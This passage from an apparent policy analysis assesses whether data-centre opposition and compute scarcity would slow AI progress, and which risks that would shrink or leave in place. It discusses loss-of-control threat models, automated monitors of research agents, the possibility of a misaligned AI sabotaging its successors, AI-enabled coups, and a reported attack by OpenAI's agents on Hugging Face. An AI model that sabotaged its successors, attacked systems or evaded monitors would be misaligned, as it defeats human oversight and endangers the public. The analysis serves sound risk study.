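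Other forecasters sound more pessimistic. ABI Research's *2026 U.S. Midterm Elections to Slow New Data Center Construction* (2026) predicts a sharp slowdown in new construction from 2027 and identifies the 276 GW still at the planning stage as most at risk. Part of the difference is that Rystad Energy already expected companies to build only 121 of the 300 GW announced for 2027 to 2030, which excluded many of the projects that voters might now block. Zeitlin's *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers* cites an analysis that puts 25 GW under construction in Texas and 90 GW at an early stage without permits.

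Local opposition also matters less when projects are late anyway. Goldman Sachs expects only about half of the AI capacity scheduled through 2028 to open on time, compared with a historical rate of 72 percent. The main causes of delay are shortages of materials, chips and power. If a developer has to wait a year for a transformer, a six-month permit pause during that year may not delay the project further.

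Developers can also move their projects. One analyst quoted by Doan and colleagues thinks Texas projects without power or permits will "probably go to Louisiana, Oklahoma or nowhere". ABI Research expects large training clusters to move to remote sites with their own power, federal land, the Nordic countries, Canada and the Gulf. A developer can train a model in one country and sell it in another, so moving a training cluster abroad need not slow frontier AI development once the new site has power.

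However, places that are friendlier to data centers may not stay that way. The city council of Edmond, Oklahoma, voted unanimously on 9 November to extend its moratorium until the end of June 2027, according to Greenwood's *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (2026).

### Electricity bills, jobs or dangerous AI?

How long the opposition lasts depends partly on why people object. If they mainly fear higher electricity bills, companies can offer to pay the added costs, but that will not change the minds of people who fear losing their jobs to AI or think AI is dangerous.

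National polls do not show whether voters object to AI itself or only to data centres. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* cites an NBC exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but that figure combines the two. An October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos found that 72 percent opposed new data centres in their community and 66 percent opposed them anywhere in the country. The small gap suggests that most opponents object to more than local noise or traffic. It does not show that they object to AI, because data centres can also raise bills for people who live far away.

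People who talk to voters mostly hear about costs. An organiser in northern Florida told Capital B that utility bills and data centres came up at almost every door. A statewide poll in Ohio found 55 percent opposed to data centres in their communities, and the director of the institute behind the poll pointed to rising electricity bills and a vulnerable grid, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). Hinojosa's conditions for lifting her planned pause also include protecting household bills, along with giving communities a voice and ending tax incentives.

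The local ballot measures also dealt with power, size and public consent. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a town can regulate land use but not how OpenAI trains its models. Voters who feared AI itself would have had to express that fear through a zoning vote.

National politicians talk more about AI. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez call data centres a threat to millions of jobs as well as to the environment, according to The Real News Network. VandeHei and Allen also list fear of job losses among voters' reasons for opposition. Cost and local control are still the best-documented motives, but this evidence doesn't show how much opposition would remain if companies dealt with both.

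To reduce public opposition, some developers offer credits towards household electricity bills, and Amazon and Google have begun to drop the non-disclosure agreements that kept their projects secret. Barkin and colleagues are less worried about governors who set conditions than about those who want a pause, because a developer can meet conditions, such as paying for a grid upgrade or changing its cooling system, and then build.

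A rich company can afford such conditions. From January, Virginia will require new large customers to commit to 14 years of grid capacity and post collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt, or $1.5 billion for a one-gigawatt campus. By the estimate in Goldman's article, building 180 GW would cost about $10 trillion, or around $56 billion per gigawatt, so the collateral is less than 3 percent of the building cost. It will deter speculators who don't yet have customers more than it deters the companies that train frontier models.

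A stricter-sounding ban can also still allow some data centres. One Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). A developer could still build there with a cooling system that uses less water.

### What slowed nuclear power

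Nuclear power is the best-known example of a technology that met public opposition and stopped growing. American utilities ordered many reactors in the late 1960s and early 1970s. They later cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, and placed no new orders for about three decades.

Public opposition was only one reason American utilities stopped ordering nuclear plants. The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which turned many Americans against nuclear power, happened in March 1979, after the orders had stopped. By then utilities had less need for new plants. Electricity demand had grown by about 7 percent a year before the 1973 oil crisis, enough to double in a decade, but grew much more slowly afterwards.

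Reactors had also become far more expensive than utilities expected. The US Congressional Budget Office later calculated that those begun between 1966 and 1977 cost on average about three times their original estimates. Safety rules changed while plants were under construction, so builders had to redo finished work. In 1971 a federal court ordered regulators to examine each plant's environmental effects much more thoroughly.

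Public hearings and lawsuits let opponents add further delays, which were expensive because utilities paid interest for years before a plant earned anything. At 10 percent interest, a $1 billion debt grows to $1.6 billion in five years and $2.6 billion in ten. Opponents could therefore make a plant uneconomic without winning a ban.

The Shoreham plant on Long Island shows how these pressures combined. It was originally estimated to cost less than $100 million and eventually cost more than $5 billion. After Three Mile Island, regulators required emergency plans for the area around each reactor. Suffolk County decided in 1983 that it could not evacuate its residents safely and refused to take part in the planning. The finished plant never entered commercial service, and its owner agreed in 1989 to close it.

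France faced large protests too, but it built more than 50 reactors. It had a state-owned utility, a strong central government and a few standard designs. Opposition seems to have done the most damage in the United States because projects there were already slow, expensive and short of customers.

AI data centres share some of these weaknesses. Much of their construction depends on borrowed money, and the sell-off after the elections made some of that money more expensive. Idle chips also lose value during delays. Some restrictions could outlast their original purpose. In 1976 California barred new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste, and the ban was still in force more than 40 years later. The moratorium in the Sanders bill would similarly last until Congress agreed on AI safeguards.

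The comparison with nuclear power fails in several ways. A data centre typically takes 18 to 24 months to build, while many reactors took ten years or more, so opponents of a data centre have less time to organise and rules have less time to change. A power plant has to be connected to the grid it serves, but a training cluster can be almost anywhere with enough electricity. Utilities that gave up on reactors could burn coal instead. AI developers have no such substitute for compute, although better algorithms let them get more from the computers they already have.

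The largest difference in late 2026 was strong demand. Compute was scarce, so developers had good reason to pay for concessions or look for another site. If demand weakened while borrowing stayed expensive, local opposition could stop projects that it now only delays. A serious AI accident could have a similar effect by leading many governments to tighten their rules at once.

### Genetically modified crops

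Rejection can also differ by region. American farmers began planting genetically modified crops widely in 1996, and modified varieties now make up more than 90 percent of the country's maize, soybeans and cotton. The European Union approved no new modified crops for several years around 2000, and its farmers still grow very few. Some research moved abroad as a result. In 2012, the German chemical company BASF announced it would move its plant biotechnology headquarters to North Carolina.

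Genetic modification kept advancing in the countries that accepted it, and European farmers still feed their animals large amounts of imported genetically modified soy. A region that refused data centres could likewise keep using AI models trained elsewhere.

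## Which risks shrink or recede if progress slows?

Scarce money, new laws and local opposition could each slow AI development, but a slowdown would reduce some risks much more than others. It would help most where institutions cannot keep up with change, and it would narrow the advantage a leading company or country could gain over others. It would mostly postpone the risk of losing control over very capable systems, unless people used the extra time to make those systems safer. Its effect on an intelligence explosion depends on whether AI research can speed up without more compute, which researchers dispute. A slowdown would do less to reduce misuse, job losses and the gradual loss of human influence, which depend more on systems that already exist.

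### An intelligence explosion

In an *intelligence explosion*, AI systems do research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round of research even faster. One version needs only better software, so it could happen without more chips. The argument for it has four premises.

1. AI systems become able to do most of the work of AI research.
2. Their discoveries make AI systems better researchers, or let more of them run on the same chips.
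3. Each round of discoveries speeds up research by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of the next round. *(Needs rapid progress.)*
4. Research does not run short of anything else it needs, such as compute for experiments.

Progress can accelerate even as problems get harder. Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI could advance, illustrated this in a talk at Anthropic in September 2023. Suppose one AI worker writes a research paper a month, and three papers contain enough ideas to double its efficiency. Two copies can then run on the same chips. If the next doubling takes four papers, the two workers finish in two months, compared with three for the first doubling, so progress speeds up. If it takes eight papers, they need four months, and progress slows.

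In this example, if the number of papers needed per doubling keeps rising by a third, successive doublings take 3, 2, 1.3 and 0.9 months. An infinite series of them would take nine months in total, though in practice something would stop it first. If each doubling instead takes 8/3 times as many papers as the one before, the doublings take 3, 4, 5.3 and 7.1 months.

The equation for algorithmic progress gives the general condition. Write A for the efficiency of the algorithms and R for total research effort. As before, λ measures how much extra effort speeds up discovery and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Then

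growth rate of A ∝ R^λ / A^β

If AI does all the research and the number of AI workers rises in proportion to A, we can replace R with A:

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up as A rises if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1. This ratio is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If two workers do exactly twice the work of one (λ = 1), r is about 2.4 in the example with four papers and 0.7 in the one with eight.

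Estimates of r from real data are close to the dividing line. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists central estimates from 0.8 to 1.9 for chess programs, image recognition and language models, with wide margins of error.

People still do part of AI research, so Tadepalli also asks how quickly AI takes over their tasks. An explosion requires AI to become both more efficient and able to do more tasks, fast enough in each case. Without the efficiency gains, developers have to spread the same chips over more work as AI takes on more tasks, and if AI only becomes more efficient, the remaining human work slows research down.

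Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for the spread of AI to new tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. An explosion requires both to be above 1, which happened in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too weak and the model leaves out compute for experiments. Efficiency was the more limiting of the two in 80 percent of the simulations, which is a firmer result.

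### Would scarce compute stop it?

AI researchers need compute to test their ideas. If every idea needs a large experiment and a company can run only 100 such experiments a month, even a million AI researchers can test only 100 ideas a month, though they may choose better ones.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily research labour can replace compute. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, a period when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. They estimated the *elasticity of substitution*, which is the percentage by which companies increase compute per researcher when compute becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to wages. If the elasticity is above 1, labour can replace compute well enough for an intelligence explosion to be possible, but if it is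 below 1, a fixed amount of compute eventually limits research, however many AI researchers there are.

The answer depended on how they defined the compute that research needs. Using raw compute, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58. When they instead assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models, so that experiments get more expensive as models grow, the estimate was −0.10. This is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour cannot replace missing experiments at all.

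The data cannot show which version is right. There were only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs only 10 percent. An error in the assumed ratio would not affect the results if the true ratio was constant, but the results from both versions could be wrong if it changed over the decade.

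Davidson considers the need for experiments the strongest objection to an explosion, but not a decisive one. AI researchers could find bugs before an experiment starts, stop uninformative runs early and test more ideas on small models. OpenAI predicted the performance of one of its GPT models from experiments with 10,000 times less compute. Some improvements, such as better prompts and tools, need no large experiments.

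It is less clear that improvements would keep coming if training runs stopped growing. Tadepalli cites a study that accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. All but a 2.6-fold gain came from changes that help more at larger scale, so similar discoveries might help little without more compute. Cunningham and colleagues point out that developers may have found methods suited to large scale because they were scaling up, and might look for different ones if compute were fixed. This evidence makes an explosion on fixed compute less likely than past algorithmic progress alone would suggest, but does not rule it out.

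### AI research by AI in 2026

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, no AI system can yet design and develop its own successor without people. Anthropic has since published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share Claude "leads" rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

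The index shows rapid automation but is weak evidence of how much faster the work gets done. If the 26 percent of work that Claude led had taken no time and the rest had gone no faster, all the work together would have been done only 1.35 times as fast. Claude also speeds up work it does not lead, but people still have to check the results. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Outsiders cannot check the index because Anthropic published only totals, not its ratings of individual tasks.

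Cunningham and colleagues estimate that 15 percent more research effort eventually yields about one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the feedback loop to cause an explosion, each one-point gain would therefore have to make research at least 15 percent more productive, so that it could produce the next one.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that engineers' productivity actually rose by at most about 9 percent for each point that Claude models gained in score. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher, and by 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain themselves,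 but are probably getting stronger.

Later reports from Anthropic's staff would put the loop closer to the threshold. If productivity rises 15 percent per point, it doubles every 5 points, or about every four months at the public frontier's recent pace. Staff reported a doubling over the few months to October, but METR considers those polls very weak evidence. Staff productivity also overstates the gain in research, because research needs compute too.

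METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed does not show that the loop sustains itself either, because a better tool can speed up research once without setting off further acceleration. Researchers also disagree about how much faster staff would have to work to double the pace of progress. Anthropic's estimate implied roughly 40 times faster, while Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates about five times.

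One experiment suggests that AI research agents run out of ideas quickly. METR had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per attempt, much sooner than human researchers' results. If this applies to AI research in general, AI would cause short bursts of progress instead of an intelligence explosion.

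A general slowdown would postpone an intelligence explosion by delaying when AI can do most AI research. It would also reduce the risk if experiments are a bottleneck, because having less compute would then limit how much research could accelerate. To remove the risk, a slowdown would have to keep AI from taking over research or keep the returns to research below 1. Lowering the efficiency return by about 6 percent would be enough on Tadepalli's central estimate, but the top of the estimated range would require a 60 percent reduction.

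### Loss of control over more capable systems

An intelligence explosion would make AI systems harder to control, but people could also lose control of them after years of steady progress.

1. Developers build AI systems that are more capable than the people who oversee them.
2. Existing methods of control stop working on these systems, because people can no longer understand or check what they do.
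3. Developers do not find and adopt better methods in time. *(Needs rapid progress.)*
4. Some of the systems pursue goals that nobody intended and are able to act on them.

There is some evidence that AI agents act against their developers' wishes, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. This evidence doesn't show that more capable agents would do so persistently, or that people couldn't stop them.

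Davidson worries that once AI can do the work of the best AI researchers, progress may speed up just as systems gain dangerous capabilities and existing control methods begin to fail. If software progress became ten times as fast, training efficiency would improve 10,000-fold in a year, instead of about 2.5-fold. He compares this to going from GPT-2 almost to GPT-4 in one year, except that the starting point would be systems that already match human researchers.

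A slowdown helps if it gives researchers enough time to finish their work. Suppose they need 18 months to develop a reliable way to control the next generation of models. If those models arrive in 12 months, developers have to wait or go six months without adequate control. If the models arrive in 24 months, the method is ready first. But if researchers can only develop the method by studying the dangerous models, slower progress beforehand helps much less.

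How much a slowdown helps safety research also depends on its cause. Safety researchers can use the compute freed up if developers deliberately train fewer models, but if compute is scarce, they get more time with less compute per month. According to Mint, safety received about 6 percent of Anthropic's compute for AI research and development in one week of July 2026, and about 12 percent of the compute for research done by AI.

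The number of agents also limits human oversight. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August. An automated monitor checked more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked roughly 21,000 of them. Another system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, but people received only about 50 of these. Slower growth in the number and ability of agents would give people more time to improve these checks.

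Developers could also lose some safeguards by removing bottlenecks. Human code review slows research, but it can catch an agent sabotaging the systems it helps build. Davidson is concerned that a slightly misaligned AI system could make sure its successors are misaligned as well. A company that dropped human review to work faster would make such sabotage harder to detect.

A slowdown postpones this risk and reduces it to the extent that control methods improve in the meantime. It would remove the risk only if AI systems never reached the necessary capabilities.

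### A decisive lead for one company, state or small group

People could keep full control of advanced AI and still use it to take power over everyone else. The argument is as follows.

1. Advanced AI gives whoever controls it a large military, economic or political advantage.
2. One company, state or small group gets so far ahead that others cannot catch up before it acts. *(Needs rapid progress.)*
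3. AI can replace many of the people whose cooperation a seizure of power would otherwise require.
4. The leader decides to use this advantage, and nobody is able to stop it.

People who try to seize power have always needed others to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can refuse to carry out orders, and engineers can leak plans. AI systems that replaced these people and obeyed one person or group would remove that check. In an *AI-enabled coup*, a head of state, a general or the leaders of an AI company could take over a country with far fewer supporters than before.

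Rapid progress makes a lead in time more valuable. The table shows how far ahead a six-month lead would put a developer at three speeds of progress. It uses the older rate of progress in training efficiency that Davidson cites, 2.5-fold a year.

| Software progress | Gain in a year | Advantage from a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Half the older rate | 1.6-fold | 1.3-fold |
| The older rate | 2.5-fold | 1.6-fold |
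| Ten times the older rate | 10,000-fold | 100-fold |

A 1.6-fold advantage would rarely decide a conflict, because a rival could make up for it with more compute, but a 100-fold advantage would be much harder to overcome. Gains in how efficiently AI runs matter too. Davidson compares a tenfold improvement to expanding a workforce from 30 million to 300 million people.

The kind of acceleration also affects who gains power. *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) argues that an intelligence explosion based on software alone would probably concentrate power in one country or company. One that also needed better chips and more chip factories would spread power more widely, because many countries and industries would have to take part.

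However, a large lead in AI research might not produce an equally large lead in power. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could accelerate first in tasks that are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, while other abilities improve more slowly. Weapons also need factories, physical tests and trained users, and a nuclear-armed country could still deter a rival that had better software. A lead in hacking might matter sooner because hacking depends mostly on software.

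A coup would require a smaller lead than world domination. Its organisers would only have to overpower people in their own country, and they might already control its army or police. The Decoder describes a scenario from Anthropic in which AI gradually lets companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or 100,000, with authoritarian surveillance among the risks. This scenario does not require an intelligence explosion. A slowdown would postpone such a coup, and would reduce the risk if legislatures, courts and armed forces used the time to prevent any one person from controlling the most capable systems.

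Slower progress reduces the danger of a decisive lead more directly than the danger of a coup. If only public releases slowed, both dangers could increase, because the gap between insiders and everyone else would grow, perhaps without outsiders noticing.

### Institutions overwhelmed by many changes at once

Even if no AI system escapes control and nobody seizes power, AI could change society faster than governments and other institutions can respond.

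1. AI brings many large changes, such as new weapons, new means of persuasion and new scientific discoveries.
2. Institutions respond at a limited speed, because people have to gather evidence, negotiate, pass laws and train staff.
3. The changes arrive faster than institutions can deal with them. *(Needs rapid progress.)*
4. Some of the problems that institutions have not dealt with cause serious or lasting harm.

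A slowdown reduces this risk directly, and even a fairly small one could make a large difference. Suppose AI creates six major problems a year and a government can deal with four. After five years, ten problems remain. If progress slows by a third, four problems arrive each year and no backlog forms. If it slows by half, the government can also deal with one older problem each year. Real problems differ in size and affect one another, but the same logic applies whenever institutions are already close to their limit.

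The effect of a regulatory delay also depends on how much AI changes in the meantime. For example, the EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect a year before the power to enforce them. At the 2026 pace, the time horizon grows eightfold in a year, so models may be very different by the time enforcement begins. At half that pace, it grows 2.8-fold.

Cunningham and colleagues argue that rapid change could also weaken institutions. Political leaders might temporarily gain power and use it to take control of the bodies meant to restrain them. Faster change may also be harder to adjust to. They mention the "China shock", the rapid growth of Chinese imports that some economists believe hurt American workers more than a gradual increase would have.

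The main objection is that institutions do not always use extra time well. Governments often act only after a crisis, and a slower series of smaller problems might never seem urgent enough. AI could also help institutions work faster, for example by analysing evidence or drafting rules, and a slowdown would delay that help. But AI cannot replace the time people need to debate a law, hold an election or learn to trust a new system. Still, a slowdown would probably reduce this risk more reliably than the other three, because the benefit doesn't depend on solving a technical problem.

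### When a slowdown is partial, one-sided or late

These conclusions assume that AI progress slows everywhere and before any system becomes dangerous. The table shows what happens in three harder cases.

| Risk | Compute growth halves but software keeps improving | The leader slows but a rival does not | The slowdown comes just after AI reaches a dangerous level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Slightly postponed | Postponed by no more than the leader's lead | Little changed, unless AI research is also restricted |
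| Loss of control | Slightly postponed | Depends on the rival's caution | Continues for as long as the systems run |
| Decisive lead | Slightly reduced | May pass to the rival | May become permanent |
| Overwhelmed institutions | Slightly reduced | Reduced until the rival catches up | Clearly reduced |

If software keeps improving at its old rate, halving the growth of compute slows progress by less than half. Under the theory of Whitfill and his colleagues, the time horizon would double about every 9.4 months instead of every 7 on the older trend. If better algorithms account for the faster pace of 2026, it would double every 4.7 months instead of every 4. Steady software progress would also suggest that scarce compute is not much of a bottleneck, which would make a software-driven explosion more plausible.

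If only the leader slows down, the world gains time only until the rival catches up and advances the frontier itself. The risk of losing control falls only if the rival adopts safety methods developed during the pause or is careful itself. The rival may also take the lead, and Davidson fears that this prospect would make even responsible developers less cautious. Theft could have the same result, since a careless group could use a stolen model to speed up its own research.

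A slowdown that starts too late leaves dangerous systems in use. If these systems create a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each month and run for five years without better safeguards, the probability of catastrophe over that period is about 45 percent. Stopping further progress prevents new dangers from stronger models, but people still have to restrict or secure existing ones. If AI can already sustain an intelligence explosion on existing chips, limiting new data centres will not stop it. A freeze could also preserve a leader's advantage by preventing others from catching up. However, it would give institutions time to work through their backlog.

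Developers therefore need a warning before AI reaches the dangerous level. In 2023 Davidson proposed that they pause if AI had doubled the pace of software progress compared with 2020 to 2023, unless they already had strong protections such as external oversight and security against theft by governments. He also proposed pausing once AI could independently complete a wide range of difficult research tasks. METR's estimate for Anthropic in November 2026 is close to his first warning sign, although METR used a later comparison period and measured overall progress instead of software progress alone.

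## Which risks remain or grow if progress slows?

A slowdown would leave today's models in use, and more people would gain access to them every year. Misuse, failures by AI agents, job losses and the gradual loss of human influence could therefore keep growing even if the most capable models stopped improving. How much each risk grew would depend on how quickly people adapted. A long slowdown could also create new dangers, because companies that had borrowed to build better models would have to earn the money back with their existing ones.

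### How a fixed capability spreads

It gets cheaper every year to train a model that matches an existing one. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the example of a program that recognises images. Training one to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and only $5 in 2021. They write the performance p that a developer gets for i dollars of training as

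p = f_a(f_h(i))

where f_h converts money into computing operations and f_a converts operations into performance. Better chips improve f_h, and better algorithms improve f_a.

As hardware and algorithms improve, a given performance costs less (the *access effect*) and a given budget buys more performance (the *performance effect*). The biggest spenders normally stay ahead, because the same improvement that lets a small developer match last year's best model lets the biggest spenders build a better one. But if performance reaches a ceiling, the leaders gain little from further improvements, and Pilz and colleagues expect smaller developers to catch up. A plateau would also let smaller developers catch up, as long as they could afford to train models and could learn about new methods.

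Running a model of a given capability gets cheaper too. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracked the cost of reaching a given score on science, mathematics and programming tests from April 2024 to November 2025. That cost fell five- to tenfold a year. Better algorithms account for about a threefold fall a year, and cheaper hardware and stronger competition account for the rest. Over the same period, the cost of running the most capable models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because they were bigger and reasoned for longer. The savings therefore went to people for whom older capabilities were enough, which may include many criminals.

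These savings could continue through a plateau. Even if a bust stopped chips from getting cheaper, better algorithms would still cut the cost of a $100 task to about $33 after one year and $11 after two, assuming they kept improving at the same rate.

People can also use the savings to let the same model process more tokens (fragments of text), which can improve its performance. Lyptus Research found that the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex on hacking tasks rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its token budget increased from two million to ten million, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. If the price per token fell fivefold in a year, the larger budget would then cost no more than the smaller one did before.

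### The lag of open-weight models

Anyone can download an *open-weight* model and run it on their own computers, whereas people can use a closed model only through its developer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that a developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model, monitor its use or stop people from removing its safeguards.

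In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones since January by an average of four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For example, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.6 scored 152 in April, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153 and three days before OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a longer lag for cyber capabilities.

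| Capability | Date of comparison | Evaluator | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| General, on a single gaming chip | August 2025 | Epoch AI | 6 to 12 months |
| Cyber | Most of 2025 | AISI | 6 to 10 months |
| Cyber | Mid-2026 | AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| Cyber | Early 2026 | Lyptus Research | 5.7 months |
| Cyber | October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |

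The evaluators use different tests, so the table does not show whether the cyber lag grew again after mid-2026. The general lag may be longer than it looks. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private tests and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

When the frontier is moving fast, a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in capability. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model when it came out, but was significantly less capable than the best closed American models. If the frontier stopped and open-weight developers kept their pace, that difference would disappear within months.

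### How a slowdown changes the adaptation buffer

Defenders can use the lag to prepare. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls this time the *adaptation buffer*. It begins when people can clearly see that a dangerous capability is coming and ends when the capability is widely available. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of diffusion, for example by securing hospital networks.

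Whether a slowdown lengthens the buffer depends on who slows down. Suppose closed models are 8 points ahead on Epoch's index and both closed and open models gain 2 points a month. The lag is then four months. That rate is faster than the trend of 14 to 16 points a year, at which gaining 8 points takes six or seven months. In the table, the buffer starts on the day a closed model first has the capability.

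| Who slows down | Buffer for a capability reached today | Buffer for one reached in four months |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4 months | 4 months |
| Everyone, to half speed | 8 months | 8 months |
| Only closed developers, to half speed | 4 months | 2 months |
| Only closed developers, completely | 4 months | None, if open-weight models go further |

A worldwide shortage of compute would probably slow everyone and lengthen the buffer between closed and open-weight models. If closed developers alone slowed to half speed, the buffer would shrink every month and be gone after eight months. In practice it would shrink more slowly, because some open-weight developers distil closed models and would have less to copy. Defenders would get more time to prepare for a capability that closed models already have only if open-weight developers progressed more slowly or decided not to release their models.

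Slower progress also gives more warning. If forecasters can tell that a capability is coming when the frontier is still 4 points short of it, they have two months' notice at full speed and four months' at half speed. Toner recommends better forecasting for this reason, along with short delays before developers openly release models with new capabilities.

She opposes trying to keep a fixed capability out of reach indefinitely. The hardware it requires keeps shrinking, so a government would have to watch more and more people, eventually including anyone with a good gaming computer. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* makes a similar comparison with nuclear weapons. Nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and they were enforceable only because a bomb needs enriched uranium. A slowdown at the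 frontier would not create a similar bottleneck for models people have already downloaded.

### Cyberattacks

A plateau would probably increase AI-assisted cyberattacks at first and might reduce them later. Attacks are already cheap. AISI compared two models on hacking tasks that both solved every time. At advertised prices, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each, before users received the fixes.

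These results do not show how often such attacks would succeed against a well-defended organisation. The simulated networks in AISI's tests had no active defenders, and the tests did not penalise the models for setting off alerts.

Attacks might later decline because a fixed set of tools can find only so many flaws. Suppose an AI model can find 1,000 exploitable flaws in widely used software, and defenders fix a tenth of the remaining ones each month. After a year 282 are left, and after two years 80. If a stronger model exposes another 1,000 flaws every six months, the number instead rises over time and eventually stays above 1,100, even just before each release, when it is lowest. Real software also gains new flaws as programmers add features, so the decline during a plateau would be slower than in this example.

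According to *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay on ways advanced AI could go badly, AI will probably end up helping defenders more than attackers, though attackers may adopt it sooner. Companies neglect security partly because programmers' time is expensive, and hospitals and city governments often cannot afford staff to install every update. AI agents could do both kinds of work cheaply.

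How long attackers stay ahead matters more than which side AI favours in the end. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic of open release who says a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The same article reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. A large technology company can do that at short notice, but many of the organisations most exposed to ransomware would need funding and the extra years a plateau gives them.

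### Biological misuse

Current models may already make some misuse of biology easier, but they probably cannot help with other kinds yet. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that it had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. A slowdown would delay help with novel weapons, but the help available to well-resourced attackers would remain and could spread.

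It is less clear how much AI helps novices. Toner cites OpenAI's judgement that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. But a randomised trial published in 2026 found no clear benefit. In the trial, 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks modelled on work with viruses. Of those who could use AI, 5.2 percent completed the whole series, compared with 6.6 percent of those who had only the internet.

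That compares four people with five, so the trial could detect only a very large effect. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and a pooled analysis estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial ran in the summer of 2025, so it does not show how much the stronger models of 2026 can help novices.

Companies train closed models to refuse dangerous biological questions and can block users who persist. The essay on how AI could go badly argues that such restrictions only "buy time", because open-weight models keep advancing. Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* adds that nobody can detect misuse of a model that runs on the attacker's own hardware. If open-weight models follow closed ones in biology as they do elsewhere, they would reach the level of Mythos 5 even during a plateau.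 The lag may not be the same in biology, though, and AISI warns that its cyber results are not evidence about other capabilities.

A limit on large training runs would also not cover many specialised biological models. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about 10^20 operations to train. The pause in Sanders's bill would start at 10^25 operations, 100,000 times as many.

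Attackers still need materials and equipment, and they have to produce and spread a biological weapon undetected. These obstacles help explain why biological attacks are rare and cyberattacks are common. But once a biological attack begins, defenders may be at a disadvantage. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable model might not find a cure for something that a weaker model helped design.

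The best defences therefore have to exist before an attack, and many of them do not involve AI. Toner's examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring for new diseases, stockpiling protective equipment and preparing to make vaccines quickly. Four months is too short to do much of this, but a plateau of several years might be long enough if governments used the time.

### Failures by AI agents

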